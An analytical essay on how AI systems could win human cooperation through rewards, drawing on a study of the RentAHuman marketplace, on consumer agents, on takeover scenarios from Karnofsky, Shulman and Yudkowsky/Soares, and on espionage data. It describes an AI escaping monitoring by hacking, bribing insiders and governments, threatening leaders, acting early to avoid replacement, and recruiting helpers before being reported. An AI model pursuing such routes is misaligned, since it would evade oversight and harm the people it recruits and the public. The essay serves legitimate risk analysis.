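# Recruiting People with Rewards: How AI Systems Could Obtain Cooperation Without Hacking

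## Recruitment, hacking and social engineering defined

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. Many goals require something those tools can't supply. Software can't carry a parcel across a city, and people hold many of the keys, passwords and signatures that an agent might need. An agent with a harmful goal could try to get what it lacks by breaking into a computer system, tricking somebody, or offering somebody a reward for helping. People have long used bribes to get others to break rules.

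Suppose a company keeps a confidential contract on a computer in a locked office, and an outsider wants a copy. The outsider could find a flaw in the company's remote login software, enter the network and copy the file without any employee's help. The outsider could also phone an employee, pose as the company's auditor and ask the employee to email the contract. Or the outsider could offer an employee $5,000 for a copy while openly admitting to having no right to it.

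An attack vector is a route by which an attacker reaches a target, and the outsider has just considered three. Exploiting the login flaw is technical intrusion, which means gaining access through a flaw in software, hardware or configuration. This is also called "hacking", though in everyday speech that word often includes the phone call too. The phone call is social engineering, which means getting a person to give access or help by deceiving or pressuring them. Paying the employee is recruitment, which means getting a person's help by offering something they want in exchange. Money is the obvious offer, but status or protection can also work.

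Bribery doesn't fit neatly into the large security literature on social engineering. In the glossary entry *social engineering* from NIST, the US standards agency, every definition involves tricking or deceiving someone, and none mentions payment. *What are social engineering attacks?*, from the trade publication TechTarget, defines the term more broadly, as psychological manipulation that gets people to break normal security procedures. A bribe does get people to break procedures, but TechTarget also describes attackers as concealing their identities and motives, and the outsider with the $5,000 has been open about the motive.

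The reason security researchers worry about people largely applies to bribery too. IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)* states that even technically hardened systems were vulnerable once attackers could deceive the people with authorised access. An employee's access works equally well whether the employee uses it because of a lie or a payment.

The phone call and the payment differ in whether the person would still help if they knew the truth about the deal, including who is asking, what the help is for and what they will actually get. The employee who emails the contract to a fake auditor would stop on learning that there is no audit, while the employee who takes the $5,000 already knows the truth and helps anyway. This test does not apply to technical intrusion, which needs no helper. A helper is anyone who does something for the recruiter, whether or not they know what it is for.

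The distinction matters because it affects how a company can stop an employee from helping. If a colleague warns the first employee that the auditor is fake, the attack ends. The same warning would not stop the second employee, so the company has to change what that employee stands to gain or lose.

### Hard cases

Security training commonly lists "quid pro quo" (Latin for "something for something") as a type of social engineering. In the usual example, a caller claims to be from the help desk and offers to fix an employee's slow computer in exchange for a password. This is social engineering, even though it looks like a trade, because the employee would hang up if they knew the caller had nothing to do with the help desk. If the caller instead admits to being a stranger, offers a gift card for the password and actually sends the card, an employee who accepts has sold the password. That is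 recruitment, although a training course might well put both calls under the same heading.

Honest pay for a task with a hidden purpose is harder to classify. Suppose a worker on a gig site accepts $25 to photograph the entrance of an office building, takes the photographs and gets the money. The job description was accurate but omitted that the client is planning a burglary. The test has to be whether disclosing the omitted information would have changed the worker's answer. Requiring the recruiter to disclose everything would be too strict, because ordinary commerce leaves things out all the time, as when a courier delivers a box without asking what is in it.

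A worker who takes the photographs without knowing that they serve a harmful plan is an unwitting helper, though there are many degrees between knowing and not knowing, and they matter for responsibility. A worker who would have taken the photographs anyway was simply recruited, while one who would have refused if told about the plan was both recruited with money and deceived by the recruiter's silence. The same job listing can therefore recruit one person and also deceive another, so classifying a case depends on what happened between the recruiter and that particular person, which the wording of the offer cannot settle.

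A truthful offer also includes who is making it, since some people would do a job for a human client but refuse it for a machine. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. They collected all 303 job listings publicly visible on one day that month. Of these, 99 had been posted through channels built for software rather than through the website. Yet the client-type field read "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 of those. Some of those clients may really have been human, since a person can use a software channel too, but workers had no reliable way to find out.

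When a promised reward never arrives, whether the person was recruited or socially engineered depends on the facts at the time they agreed. If the recruiter never meant to pay, the offer was social engineering, because the person would have refused had they known. If the recruiter meant to pay and a bank then froze the account, the person was recruited and is now owed money. The person may be unable to tell which happened. One of the two researchers tried a harmless job on the marketplace, following a public Instagram page and sending a screenshot as proof. The client never accepted the application and never paid. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker's place as filled, which Mehta and Deshkumar read as consistent with clients who collect the work and disappear. It is also consistent with clients who changed their minds and closed the listing.

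The test gives the wrong result for threats. Suppose the outsider threatens to publish the employee's medical records unless the employee brings the contract. The employee understands what the outsider wants and what will happen otherwise, and brings the contract. The test alone would count this as recruitment. But the definition of recruitment also requires the recruiter to offer something the person wants, and "I will leave you alone" doesn't count when the recruiter is the source of the danger. Blackmail therefore goes with social engineering, as a form of pressure, although the line between offers and threats blurs when the reward is protection. NIST's definitions don't obviously cover a threat that involves no deception.

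The test has weaknesses even where it gives the right answer. It depends on what someone would have done in a situation that never occurred, which even that person may not know. Learning the truth can also lead someone to demand more money rather than refuse outright. The worker who took $25 for photographs might refuse to help a burglar for $25 but agree for $5,000. It seems fair to say that this worker was deceived, because the test concerns the deal they were actually offered, but that doesn't mean nobody could have recruited them.

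Real operations also mix the routes. An outsider might pay an employee for a password, use it to get onto the network, and then exploit a software flaw to reach the contract. The labels "recruitment" and "hacking" therefore apply to individual steps rather than the whole operation. A defender who blocks any necessary step stops the rest of the operation.

### Who recruits, and whom

When the outsider is an AI system rather than a person, it matters a lot whose aim the recruitment serves.

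The most ordinary possibility is a person using an AI, such as a fraudster who has an agent write the offers, answer the replies and arrange the payments. In *The Coasean Singularity*, an economics paper on AI agents in markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues give three reasons for handing a transaction to an intermediary: the intermediary's time is cheaper, it is better at the task, or the person wants to obscure their identity. They have shoppers and house buyers in mind, but all three reasons would also appeal to a fraudster, especially the last.

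An agent can also exceed its instructions. For example, a user might ask an agent to get a building permit approved quickly, and the agent might offer the clerk a gift. The user never asked for a bribe and might be horrified to hear of it.

An agent may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, an agent that aims to keep itself running might pay someone to host a copy of it on a private server. Because no person wanted that outcome, there is no one behind the agent who might lose interest or become afraid to continue.

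Mehta and Deshkumar use slightly different categories. Their first type of adversary is a malicious human who automates abuse through the marketplace, and they found direct evidence of it. They call their second type an "autonomous agent with misaligned goals", but they describe an agent that uses the marketplace in ways its user did not anticipate or approve, which is closer to the agent with the building permit. The evidence for this type is suggestive at best. For instance, an account bearing the name of a coding assistant had posted tasks for people, but the researchers couldn't rule out that a human was operating it. Nothing in their data points to an agent with aims of its own. Their third type is an agent that an attacker has hijacked through prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in material the agent reads. They saw no case of this. A hijacked agent serves the attacker's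 aim, so it belongs with the people who use an AI, even though the AI is someone else's.

The people whom any of these recruiters might approach also differ, mainly in what they can provide and how much they can see.

An agent's user is the easiest person for it to reach. The two are already in conversation, the user has some reason to trust the agent, and the user controls its accounts and permissions. The user also has the best view of what the agent has been doing, which makes it harder for the agent to hide an ulterior purpose.

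A stranger hired online, by contrast, can do physical tasks in a particular place but usually has no special access. Workers on the marketplace saw the description of a task but not the objective behind it. The median listing drew 29 applications, so willing people were not scarce.

An insider is a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or decisions, such as an employee with a key to a locked office. Insiders are the most valuable people to recruit because they already have access. They generally have more to lose than a stranger hired for a $25 job, and know more about the value of what they are handing over.

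These groups overlap. An employee who works all day with a Dot, one of OpenAI's personal agents, is its user and, from the employer's point of view, an insider. When OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026, it left them off by default for large organisations (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). By 2 December, they were on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for such organisations (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

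### What consumer agents can do now

To recruit people, an agent must be able to contact them and give them something. Consumers can now get agents with many of the tools for this, for free or for $20 a month.

Each Dot runs on its own cloud computer with a browser, and OpenAI's plugins link it to over 4,000 apps, Keverenge reports. It can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. With permission, it can also fill in the user's saved passwords on websites. A Dot does not yet have its own email address, but OpenAI plans to provide one soon, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. People will then be able to copy a Dot into an email thread and have it find a meeting time that suits everyone. OpenAI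 also suggests having a Dot help to rearrange volunteers' shifts at an event, an innocent task that involves coordinating what several people will do.

Dots in the United States pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November. The wallet gives the Dot a payment token instead of the user's card details. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan.

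Muse, the rival agent that Meta announced on 10 September 2026, has similar abilities. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says that it sends emails, fills out forms, books travel and negotiates for its user, and that it pays with a single-use card number. It can also phone customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), which cites a user who said it had negotiated a lower internet bill. Meta says that Muse asks before it sends an email or buys anything. A separate agent, the Sentinel, has to approve everything that Muse sends to the internet.

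None of this amounts to a recruiting tool. Meta describes checkout at shops and doesn't mention paying a private person for a job. Some businesses won't deal with these agents, and Amazon has denied Muse access to its website. Still, shopping can resemble hiring. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a Dot worked out that its user was going to miss dinner, suggested two food deliveries and waited for approval to order. If the user approves, a stranger is paid to deliver a meal because an agent suggested it.

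The approval step's protection depends on who is recruiting. It doesn't stop a fraudster who uses an agent, because the fraudster approves the payments. It should catch an agent that exceeds its instructions if the user reads the request before touching the fingerprint sensor. An agent with its own aims would first need its user's cooperation, because it would have to get consent to each payment, honestly or otherwise. Steele reports that OpenAI's goal is to give the agents more control over purchases eventually, so the check isn't meant to stay in its present form. The check also applies only to these products. A developer who connects an agent directly to a marketplace like RentAHuman, which holds payments in escrow (with a third party until the task is done), decides whether any approval is required.

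## The argument that AI systems could win cooperation with rewards

Long before consumers could buy AI agents, writers on AI risk argued that an AI system could get physical things done by enlisting people. They were responding to a common doubt that software without a body could do serious harm. Most of them had in mind systems with their own aims, far more capable than today's consumer agents, and scenarios in which control over whole societies was at stake. They usually mentioned recruitment as one tool among several, so the argument has to be pieced together.

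### Where the argument comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), an early source, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system with "cognitive superpowers", meaning abilities vastly beyond human ones at tasks such as hacking and planning. Holden Karnofsky summarised these superpowers in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes. His list includes manipulating human psychology and quickly generating vast wealth, which the system or "any human allies" would control. The summary doesn't explain why anyone would become an ally.

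To avoid relying on superhuman abilities, Karnofsky assumed AI systems about as capable as people but in enormous numbers. He estimated that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. Because people could switch off their servers, he argued, the AIs would look for an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers, do research and build equipment. Human allies could rent the servers and acquire the property. Since the headquarters would officially belong to people, the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger. In return, the AIs could give their allies valuable inventions and instructions for making a lot of money.

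The same Cold Takes post lists several ways to win allies: manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and "genuine promises" that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better. Only the promises and the money count as recruitment, and the rest is social engineering. Karnofsky had no reason to separate the two categories, because any of these methods would get the servers rented.

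Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky thanked for discussing the post, gave a longer account in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his scenario, an AI system first hacks the computers that run its training and monitoring software, so it can escape supervision without any person's help. It recruits people later, at two very different scales.

On a small scale, an AI system could steal money, perhaps in cryptocurrency, and use it to hire people. Patel objected that the financial system is full of delays and regulations, and that somebody has to open a bank account in person. Shulman agreed that nobody would build a national army out of stolen billions. He claimed only that a system could contact people electronically and hire them, including criminals, "under false appearances". Many of these hires would therefore be partly deceived.

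At the large scale, an escaped system could bargain with governments by offering what Shulman called "positive inducements". A country that has fallen behind in AI might trade a great deal for the most advanced technology, which the escaped system embodies. The system could ask North Korea, China or Russia for workers and physical infrastructure, then use them to build robots and server farms under its own control.

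Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss the idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they suggest that AIs might at first pay individuals to act for them, or steal their secrets and blackmail them. The book also tells a story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide of the same name, Sable befriends isolated people, uses human proxies to set up social media personas, has a human intermediary get robots into a remote barn and bribes researchers for access to biological laboratories. Yudkowsky and Soares call such details speculative illustrations and predict only the ending, in which humanity loses. The story therefore illustrates what they mean by human help but isn't evidence that the bribes would work.

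None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. Put together, it rests on five premises:

1. Some steps in the system's plan need people.
2. The system has, or can promise, something that people want.
3. It can reach many of them.
4. Some of the people it reaches accept.
5. Enough of them accept before exposure stops the effort.

If all five hold, an AI system could get the help it needs by rewarding people. But they must all hold for the same plan, and the plans in these sources range from renting a server to enlisting a nuclear power. We can infer very little about what a government would do from evidence that strangers will take photographs for $25.

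### Does the system need people?

Today's AI systems depend on people to mine metals, run power stations and repair machines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when that will change. Cotra guessed that it currently takes tens of millions of people to sustain the AI population, and thought it more likely than not that AI could do without them entirely within ten years. Lee put the chance at under 10% within twenty years. He pointed to awkward jobs scattered around the world, such as climbing telephone poles or threading cables through crawl spaces. Even if a robot could do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there for the other 1%.

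This is good support for the claim that AI systems need human labour, but it doesn't show that they would have to recruit the workers themselves. The miner in Chile already goes to work because an employer pays for it. An AI system has to recruit somebody only for a step that ordinary business doesn't already carry out, or that the workers would refuse if they understood it.

AIs might be able to set up Karnofsky's secret headquarters, his best-known example of a job for human allies, without human help. In footnotes to his Cold Takes post, he notes that an AI could rent computing power by impersonating a customer, since renting server time generally doesn't require anyone to show up, and that it could sign a contract digitally and wire the money itself. He also describes AIs that use a company's own servers as their headquarters while faking the work they are supposed to be doing. AIs more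 clearly need human allies for tasks that require someone to be physically present or hold an official position.

Automation could eventually remove the need for human help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes this argument about people who use AI to seize power. At present even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. Advanced AI could let a leader replace them with systems loyal to one person, which would eliminate "the need to gain human supporters for a coup". It could also develop weapons without employees who might blow the whistle. The paper is concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts, including at physical work. If such AI could replace a leader's soldiers, a misaligned system that controlled the same machines could do without human soldiers too.

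Shulman accepted much of this. He told Patel that if AI systems wait while people build a largely automated military, the takeover could consist of the machines disobeying an order. In his account, human helpers matter mainly when a system moves early. It might do so because it expects its developers to replace it with a newer system, or because it might be discovered if it waits.

Before automation makes human helpers unnecessary, however, it reduces the number an AI would need. Cotra and Lee disagreed about how far that number could fall in practice. Cotra asked about a thousand unskilled people wearing head cameras and getting instructions from an AI through earpieces. Lee thought that society could in principle run that way a decade or more before robots could do everything, but that it would take many more than a thousand people, and he hoped they wouldn't put up with it. Cotra worried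 that if a few thousand people or fewer were enough, an AI might take over with the help of a small group that it had coerced or that had chosen to change sides. If she is right, automation will make recruitment more dangerous for a while before making it unnecessary.

### What could the system offer?

An AI system could earn money, steal it or ask for it. As an example of stealing, Shulman cites North Korea, whose intelligence services steal money around the world. He told Patel that North Korea's capabilities are "puny" next to those of the United States or China. If a relatively weak hacking force can fund itself this way, a stronger one presumably could too.

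Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X, which asked for funds to hire a server. AI Frontiers reports that it came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency through donations from its audience. But these donors were giving money to the account, and the argument is about AI systems paying people to do things for them. It is also unclear how much the model was responsible for the donations. *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, the Collective Intelligence Project's interview with Truth Terminal's creator, discusses where the agent in Truth Terminal is and whether it is the model. If people shaped the posts or controlled the wallet, this was partly a case of people using an AI to attract donations.

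An AI system could offer governments the technology itself. Shulman suggested to Patel that the intellectual property in an advanced AI system might be worth as much as the planet. He was imagining a world in which such a system could transform a country's industry and army within a year or two. A country that expected its rivals to make this transformation first would value the technology very highly.

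An AI system starts out owning nothing, which is a problem for this premise. A shopping agent's budget belongs to its user, who has to approve the purchases. An agent with aims of its own would have to take or divert money before it could pay anyone, and in Shulman's version it does so by hacking. This kind of recruitment therefore depends on technical intrusion instead of replacing it, so stopping the theft would also stop the hiring.

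A promise of future reward needs no money up front, which may be why Karnofsky included promises, but the other person has to believe it. Shulman admitted that there would "obviously" be trust issues and proposed that the system hand over some things whose benefits a partner could verify immediately.

### Can it reach enough people?

The easiest premise to grant is that AI systems can reach many people. One agent can write to more people in an hour than a human recruiter could meet in a year, and it can hold all the resulting conversations at once. People have already signed up on sites where agents can contact them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites RentAHuman's own figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups, although signing up takes less commitment than doing a job, and the commentary's author joined mostly out of curiosity.

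Being able to contact many people helps an AI agent less when its plan needs a particular person. If only three guards hold the key to a building, it makes no difference that the agent could write to a million other people. The premise holds well for errands that any adult in the right city could run, but much less well for help from insiders, which is worth more partly because there are few of them.

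Messages also travel through email providers, phone companies and marketplaces, which can notice when an account suddenly writes to thousands of strangers. An agent that contacts as many people as it can therefore gives these companies a chance to notice it.

### Would anyone accept?

The main argument for this premise is that an agent could make an offer to many people. If only one person in 1,000 would accept a certain offer, an agent that made it to 100,000 people could still expect about 100 acceptances. The recruiter needs only the most willing people, so the typical person's honesty would not prevent it from finding help. Real acceptance rates depend on the offer and the person, and experiments on paid rule-breaking can provide some evidence about them.

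When Patel suggested that AI-written propaganda could destroy a country's morale, Shulman replied that none of this was "a magic weapon" and that "there's a lot of resistance to persuasion". He saw propaganda as one of several tools that might tip the balance.

This concession weakens the argument about rewards less than it might seem to, because a bribe, unlike propaganda, doesn't have to change what people believe or want. A clerk can think an AI company is dangerous and still want $5,000. But the clerk also has to weigh the risk of prison, loyalty to colleagues and the suspicion that the offer is a trap. Money can outweigh these concerns only up to a point, and a very generous offer may make the clerk more suspicious.

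The argument is harder to make for governments. Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to think that helping AI build robot armies was a good strategy. He could imagine an AI posing as the yakuza to get a server farm, but he hoped that even China or Russia would refuse such a bargain if they knew what they were dealing with.

"One might hope that," Shulman answered, but he explained how the hope could fail. The system could argue that it had never consented to human rule, that it wasn't hostile to people, and that it would lose little by giving its partners a good deal afterwards. It would have studied its counterparts closely, and it might negotiate better than any human politician. It could also say that if this government refused, another might accept.

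That last point seems to be the strongest. Earlier in the conversation, Shulman had compared the rivalry between great powers to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if neither does. Two lagging countries might both prefer that nobody deal with the system. But if each expects the other to deal, each may decide that being left out is too risky. Fear and distrust could therefore lead even sensible governments to accept.

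The comparison works only if a country that accepts is better off than one that refuses. A government that expects the system to turn on its partners has nothing to gain by accepting first, so Patel's doubt still applies wherever leaders believe that. Shulman's reply to Patel also relied on threats, including threats to kill individual leaders who refused. Threats are pressure rather than rewards, and without them the case for acceptance is noticeably weaker. It then rests on the government's desperation, a working sample of the technology, and the possibility that a rival will accept.

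### The conquistadors and their allies

Shulman supported the argument with the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, a comparison he credited to an OpenAI employee. The conquistadors had better weapons than their opponents, but their bands were so small that they would have died if they had fought alone. They became what Shulman called a Schelling point, an obvious thing to rally around for people who want to act together but have no agreed plan. Groups that already resented Aztec rule joined them and supplied the overwhelming majority of the fighters. Afterwards the Spaniards gradually subjugated those allies too. Patel added the example of the British East India Company, which allied with one Indian kingdom against another and slowly took over the subcontinent.

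The comparison shows that people can help a dangerous newcomer even when doing so is against their common interest. The Aztecs' enemies had no shared interest with the Aztecs that mattered more to them than winning. Each group could act sensibly given its own situation, and all of them could still lose as a result. Modern countries also have rivals they badly want to beat.

The Spanish conquest is much less useful for judging whether individuals would accept an AI system's offer. The Spaniards' allies were whole communities with armies and old grievances, and they could watch the Spaniards fight beside them. A clerk who gets an email offering $5,000 has no comparable reason to join in or way to check what the sender can do.

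The Spaniards were also safe in a way that an AI system would not be at first, because nobody in the Aztec capital could switch them off. Shulman told Patel that an AI's large server farms are identifiable and vulnerable early on, so he would expect a takeover to begin in secret if it could. Building alliances openly, as the Spaniards did, would end that secrecy. Alliances also don't fully explain the conquest, since smallpox, which the invaders brought, killed a great many of the people defending the empire.

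The Spaniards' allies also had little way of knowing how the alliance would end, whereas any government considering an AI's offer can read about what happened to them. And two famous conquests can't show how often such alliances form, because the count would have to include newcomers whom the locals turned away or killed. Shulman claimed only that human factions would plausibly do much of the work of subjugating humanity while looking after themselves, and the history makes that more plausible.

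### Would enough people accept before someone reports it?

The number of helpers an AI system needs depends on its plan. In one version of the Cold Takes scenario, people have been cautious and run very few AIs. A single system hacks into some servers, copies itself and recruits "a few human allies". To outsiders, the operation might look like people renting computers to trade on financial markets. Shulman argued to Patel that a system needs fewer allies if it can make each one stronger. He gave the example of the American military in Iraq, whose better-aimed weapons produced a casualty ratio that he remembered as about 100 to 1.

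Every offer that might bring in a helper might also bring in the police. Suppose an AI system makes offers one at a time. Each person, independently of the others, accepts with chance *a*, reports the offer with chance *r*, or ignores it. Suppose also that the first report ends the effort. An ignored offer costs the system only time, so what matters is whether an acceptance or a report comes first. The chance that an acceptance comes first is *a*/(*a* + *r*). To get *k* helpers, the system needs that to happen *k* times in a row, so its chance of success is

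(*a*/(*a* + *r*))^*k*

With *a* = 5% and *r* = 1%, the chance of getting one helper is 5/6, or 83%. For five helpers it is 40%, and for twenty it is about 3%. The table adds two other cases. All the rates are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Accept (*a*) | Report (*r*) | One helper | Five helpers | Twenty helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 0.01% | practically zero |
| 5% | 1% | 83% | 40% | 3% |
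| 14% | 0.5% | 97% | 84% | 50% |

The system's chance of recruiting a given number of helpers before someone reports it depends only on the ratio of acceptances to reports, not on how many people it can reach. For an even chance of getting twenty helpers, it would need about 28 acceptances for every report. The 100,000 messages that brought in 100 willing people would also produce 100 reports if one recipient in 1,000 complained, and the system would then have only a 3% chance of getting even five helpers before the first report. A marketplace with 776,000 members can keep a recruiter from running out of candidates, but it can't make up for a low ratio.

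The number of helpers also matters a lot. On these assumptions, a plan that needs one person has a fair chance even when reports are about as common as acceptances, while one that needs twenty has almost no chance unless reports are very rare. Cotra's point about automation is worrying because machines that cut the required number from twenty to one would help a recruiter far more than a better offer would.

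The model leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions make recruitment look harder than it is. Many reports lead to no action. If the authorities act on only one report in ten, the effective reporting rate in the 5% and 1% example falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of getting twenty helpers rises from 3% to 67%. A report may also reveal very little. Someone who complains about an odd request for photographs of a doorway has not exposed a burglary plan, and an unwitting helper may see no reason to complain.

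A report might also end one attempt without ending the others. If a system could make five separate attempts, each with a 40% chance of getting five helpers, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 92%. That possibility is hard to dismiss given Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies. However, the 92% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, and they wouldn't be if one public warning made everybody suspicious of similar offers.

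Other omissions make recruitment look easier than it is. In the model, everyone who accepts does the job and keeps quiet for good. In practice, some people would take the money and do nothing. If all twenty helpers were recruited but each later had a 10% chance of confessing or getting caught, there would be only a 12% chance that none was discovered. Banks and marketplaces could also notice a pattern that no single recipient sees.

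The model suits individuals better than governments. A government that accepts a deal doesn't have to hide from the police, and other countries might be unable to stop the deal even if they learned of it. Shulman told Patel that a system could quickly make its allies too dangerous to attack. Karnofsky similarly expected that an AI headquarters might gain enough weapons and human allies to make people hesitate to attack it, especially if the scale of the threat remained unclear.

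Karnofsky also doubted that warnings would lead to action in time. In Cold Takes, he guessed that there would be some warning signs of an AI takeover, but he compared the situation to civil wars and revolutions, where people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together. This is a fair point about speed, but the comparison is somewhat lopsided because revolutions that reached open fighting are easier to remember than plots that an informer ended early.

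Shulman gave a reason to think AI conspirators would be easier to expose than human ones. When Patel asked why he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover no higher than one in four or one in five, Shulman replied that a misaligned system's position is "astonishingly difficult" while people still control its servers. Training adjusts the system towards answers that human evaluators rate highly, and they would rate evidence of a conspiracy very highly. Developers can also stage apparent chances to misbehave and watch what the system does. The AI recruiter could therefore reveal the plan before any helper reported it. This protection lasts only while developers control their computers, so hacking was Shulman's first worry.

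## Money, status and protection as rewards

The number of people who would accept an AI system's offer depends partly on the reward. Much of the evidence comes from espionage, because intelligence services have spent decades offering insiders rewards for doing illegal and dangerous things.

### How intelligence services explain betrayal

Intelligence officers often sum up the reasons people spy as money, ideology, coercion (mostly blackmail) and ego, or MICE. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States.

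In the Second World War, the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's predecessor, mostly appealed to the patriotism of people living under occupation. Its advice on recruiting them ended with "DO NOT TRY TO BUY PEOPLE." Burkett (2013) writes in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article in the CIA's own journal, that this rule lost much of its force in the Cold War. He thought the CIA had since come to rely too much on MICE, and warned that an officer who assumes a spy cooperates only for money may make a committed person feel like hired help.

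He proposed replacing MICE with RASCLS, six principles of influence taken from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. People tend to return favours (reciprocation), defer to people who seem to be in charge (authority) and want what is hard to get (scarcity). They also tend to stay consistent with what they have already said or done (commitment), say yes to people they like (liking) and copy what others do (social proof).

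MICE lists things a person might want or fear, while RASCLS lists ways to influence people regardless of what they want. Much of RASCLS involves no reward in exchange for help, so it isn't recruitment. But Burkett is right that a single motive rarely explains why someone spies. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the Americans in the 1950s to support both a wife and a mistress. According to Burkett, Popov's CIA officer also strongly reminded him of his older brother, who had opposed the Soviet regime.

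### What convicted spies wanted

Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, a report for the US Defense Department, coded the motives of 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences since 1947. Adding up her three periods gives these totals:

| Motive | Had it at all | Main motive | Only motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 136 | 102 | 53 |
| Divided loyalties | 65 | 52 | 20 |
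| Disgruntlement | 59 | 27 | 11 |
| Ingratiation | 40 | 19 | 8 |
| Recognition or ego | 27 | 2 | 2 |
| Thrills | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| Coercion | 11 | 5 | 4 |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States, and ingratiation is roughly the wish to please somebody. Money was the main motive for about half of these people but the only motive for about a quarter. The share with more than one motive rose from 35% of those who began before 1980 to 67% of those who began in 1990 or later. Money was the main motive for 63% of those who began in the 1980s but only 37% of the most recent group, while divided loyalties rose to 35%. Herbig attributes part of that rise to her broader definition of espionage, which includes leaks and breaches of export controls.

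These figures are uncertain because Herbig's team inferred motives from public sources, and spies who get caught tend to describe their own motives generously. The figures also leave out everyone who refused. Taylor and Snow, who studied American spies, estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. That isn't an acceptance rate either, since most of those people never received an offer and some traitors were never caught.

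A bigger problem with reasoning from spies to AI is that 60% of Herbig's most recent group volunteered, most commonly by contacting a foreign embassy. They had decided to spy before any recruiter spoke to them. An AI system that is hiding its aims has no equivalent of an embassy for volunteers to contact, so it would have to find and persuade people who had not already decided to help.

### Money

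Small payments can persuade almost anyone to do small tasks. On RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, the tasks include taking photographs, attending meetings and tasting food (Krook, 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*). One listing was for someone to meet an agent's user outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

Tasks about this simple can be useful to a hostile state. The Swedish Defence Research Agency studied 70 people convicted of espionage in Europe between 2008 and 2024 and found that their most common method was photographing targets, which ranged from parliament buildings to shipments of military equipment. Some recruits carried out only a limited assignment. The project's leader said the recruiters of such people don't care whether they get caught, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*. More than half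 of the 70 received money, according to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*.

A small payment is enough when the worker sees little risk in the job. It usually won't buy a secret from someone who could go to prison for handing it over, although even these bribes can be surprisingly small. Herbig had payment data for 172 people. Of these, 94 received nothing, about half because the authorities caught them before they could pass on any information. Of the 78 who were paid, 28 got less than $10,000 and only four got $1 million or more. These are the prices some insiders accepted, and they are a poor guide to what it would take to persuade a colleague who never considered selling.

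Small payments can also lead to valuable access, even when no single payment looks like a bribe for it. James Fondren, a retired US Air Force officer, was trying to start a consulting business when an acquaintance, Tai Shen Kuo, proposed that he write opinion papers for a friend in Hong Kong. The friend worked for the Chinese government. Fondren received $800 to $1,500 a paper, and a few years later he took a job at the Pentagon's Pacific Command with a Top Secret clearance. He kept writing, and some of the papers now drew on classified information. He wrote 30 papers over 11 years, for a total of $24,000 to $45,000 at those rates.

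Where an AI system could get the money depends on the sum. Krook notes that an agent with its user's payment card and a login to a hiring platform can pay people. That would cover the Pepsi, but a user would probably notice $50,000 leaving the account. A misaligned system planning a large bribe would have to steal the money or earn it, perhaps by trading in financial markets, as Karnofsky suggested in Cold Takes. No such system is known to have built up a secret fund for bribes, and any that tried would still have to get the money to the insider without making a bank suspicious. Kuo avoided banks by tucking a bundle of folded notes into the shirt pocket of another Pentagon source, though a hidden camera recorded him. Software would need a helper to hand over cash.

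Money can also expose the person who takes it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for an estimated $2.7 million. On a salary of less than $70,000 a year, he paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work, which Burkett says helped expose him. If money is the person's only reason to cooperate, the recruiter has to keep paying. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, a former operations officer who had often seen Americans cut off a spy's funds to enforce discipline. Felix said that when this worked, it turned the spy into a "mere pensioner" who often supplied unreliable information.

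### Praise, belonging and attachment

Recruiters can offer status for much less money. It includes praise, a title, a place in a group, a sense of mission and the affection of someone whose opinion matters to the recruit. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar, told Science Norway that recruiters of spies are very good at making people feel valued. But in Herbig's data, recognition was a motive for 27 people and the main one for only two, so it seems to work mostly in combination with other motives.

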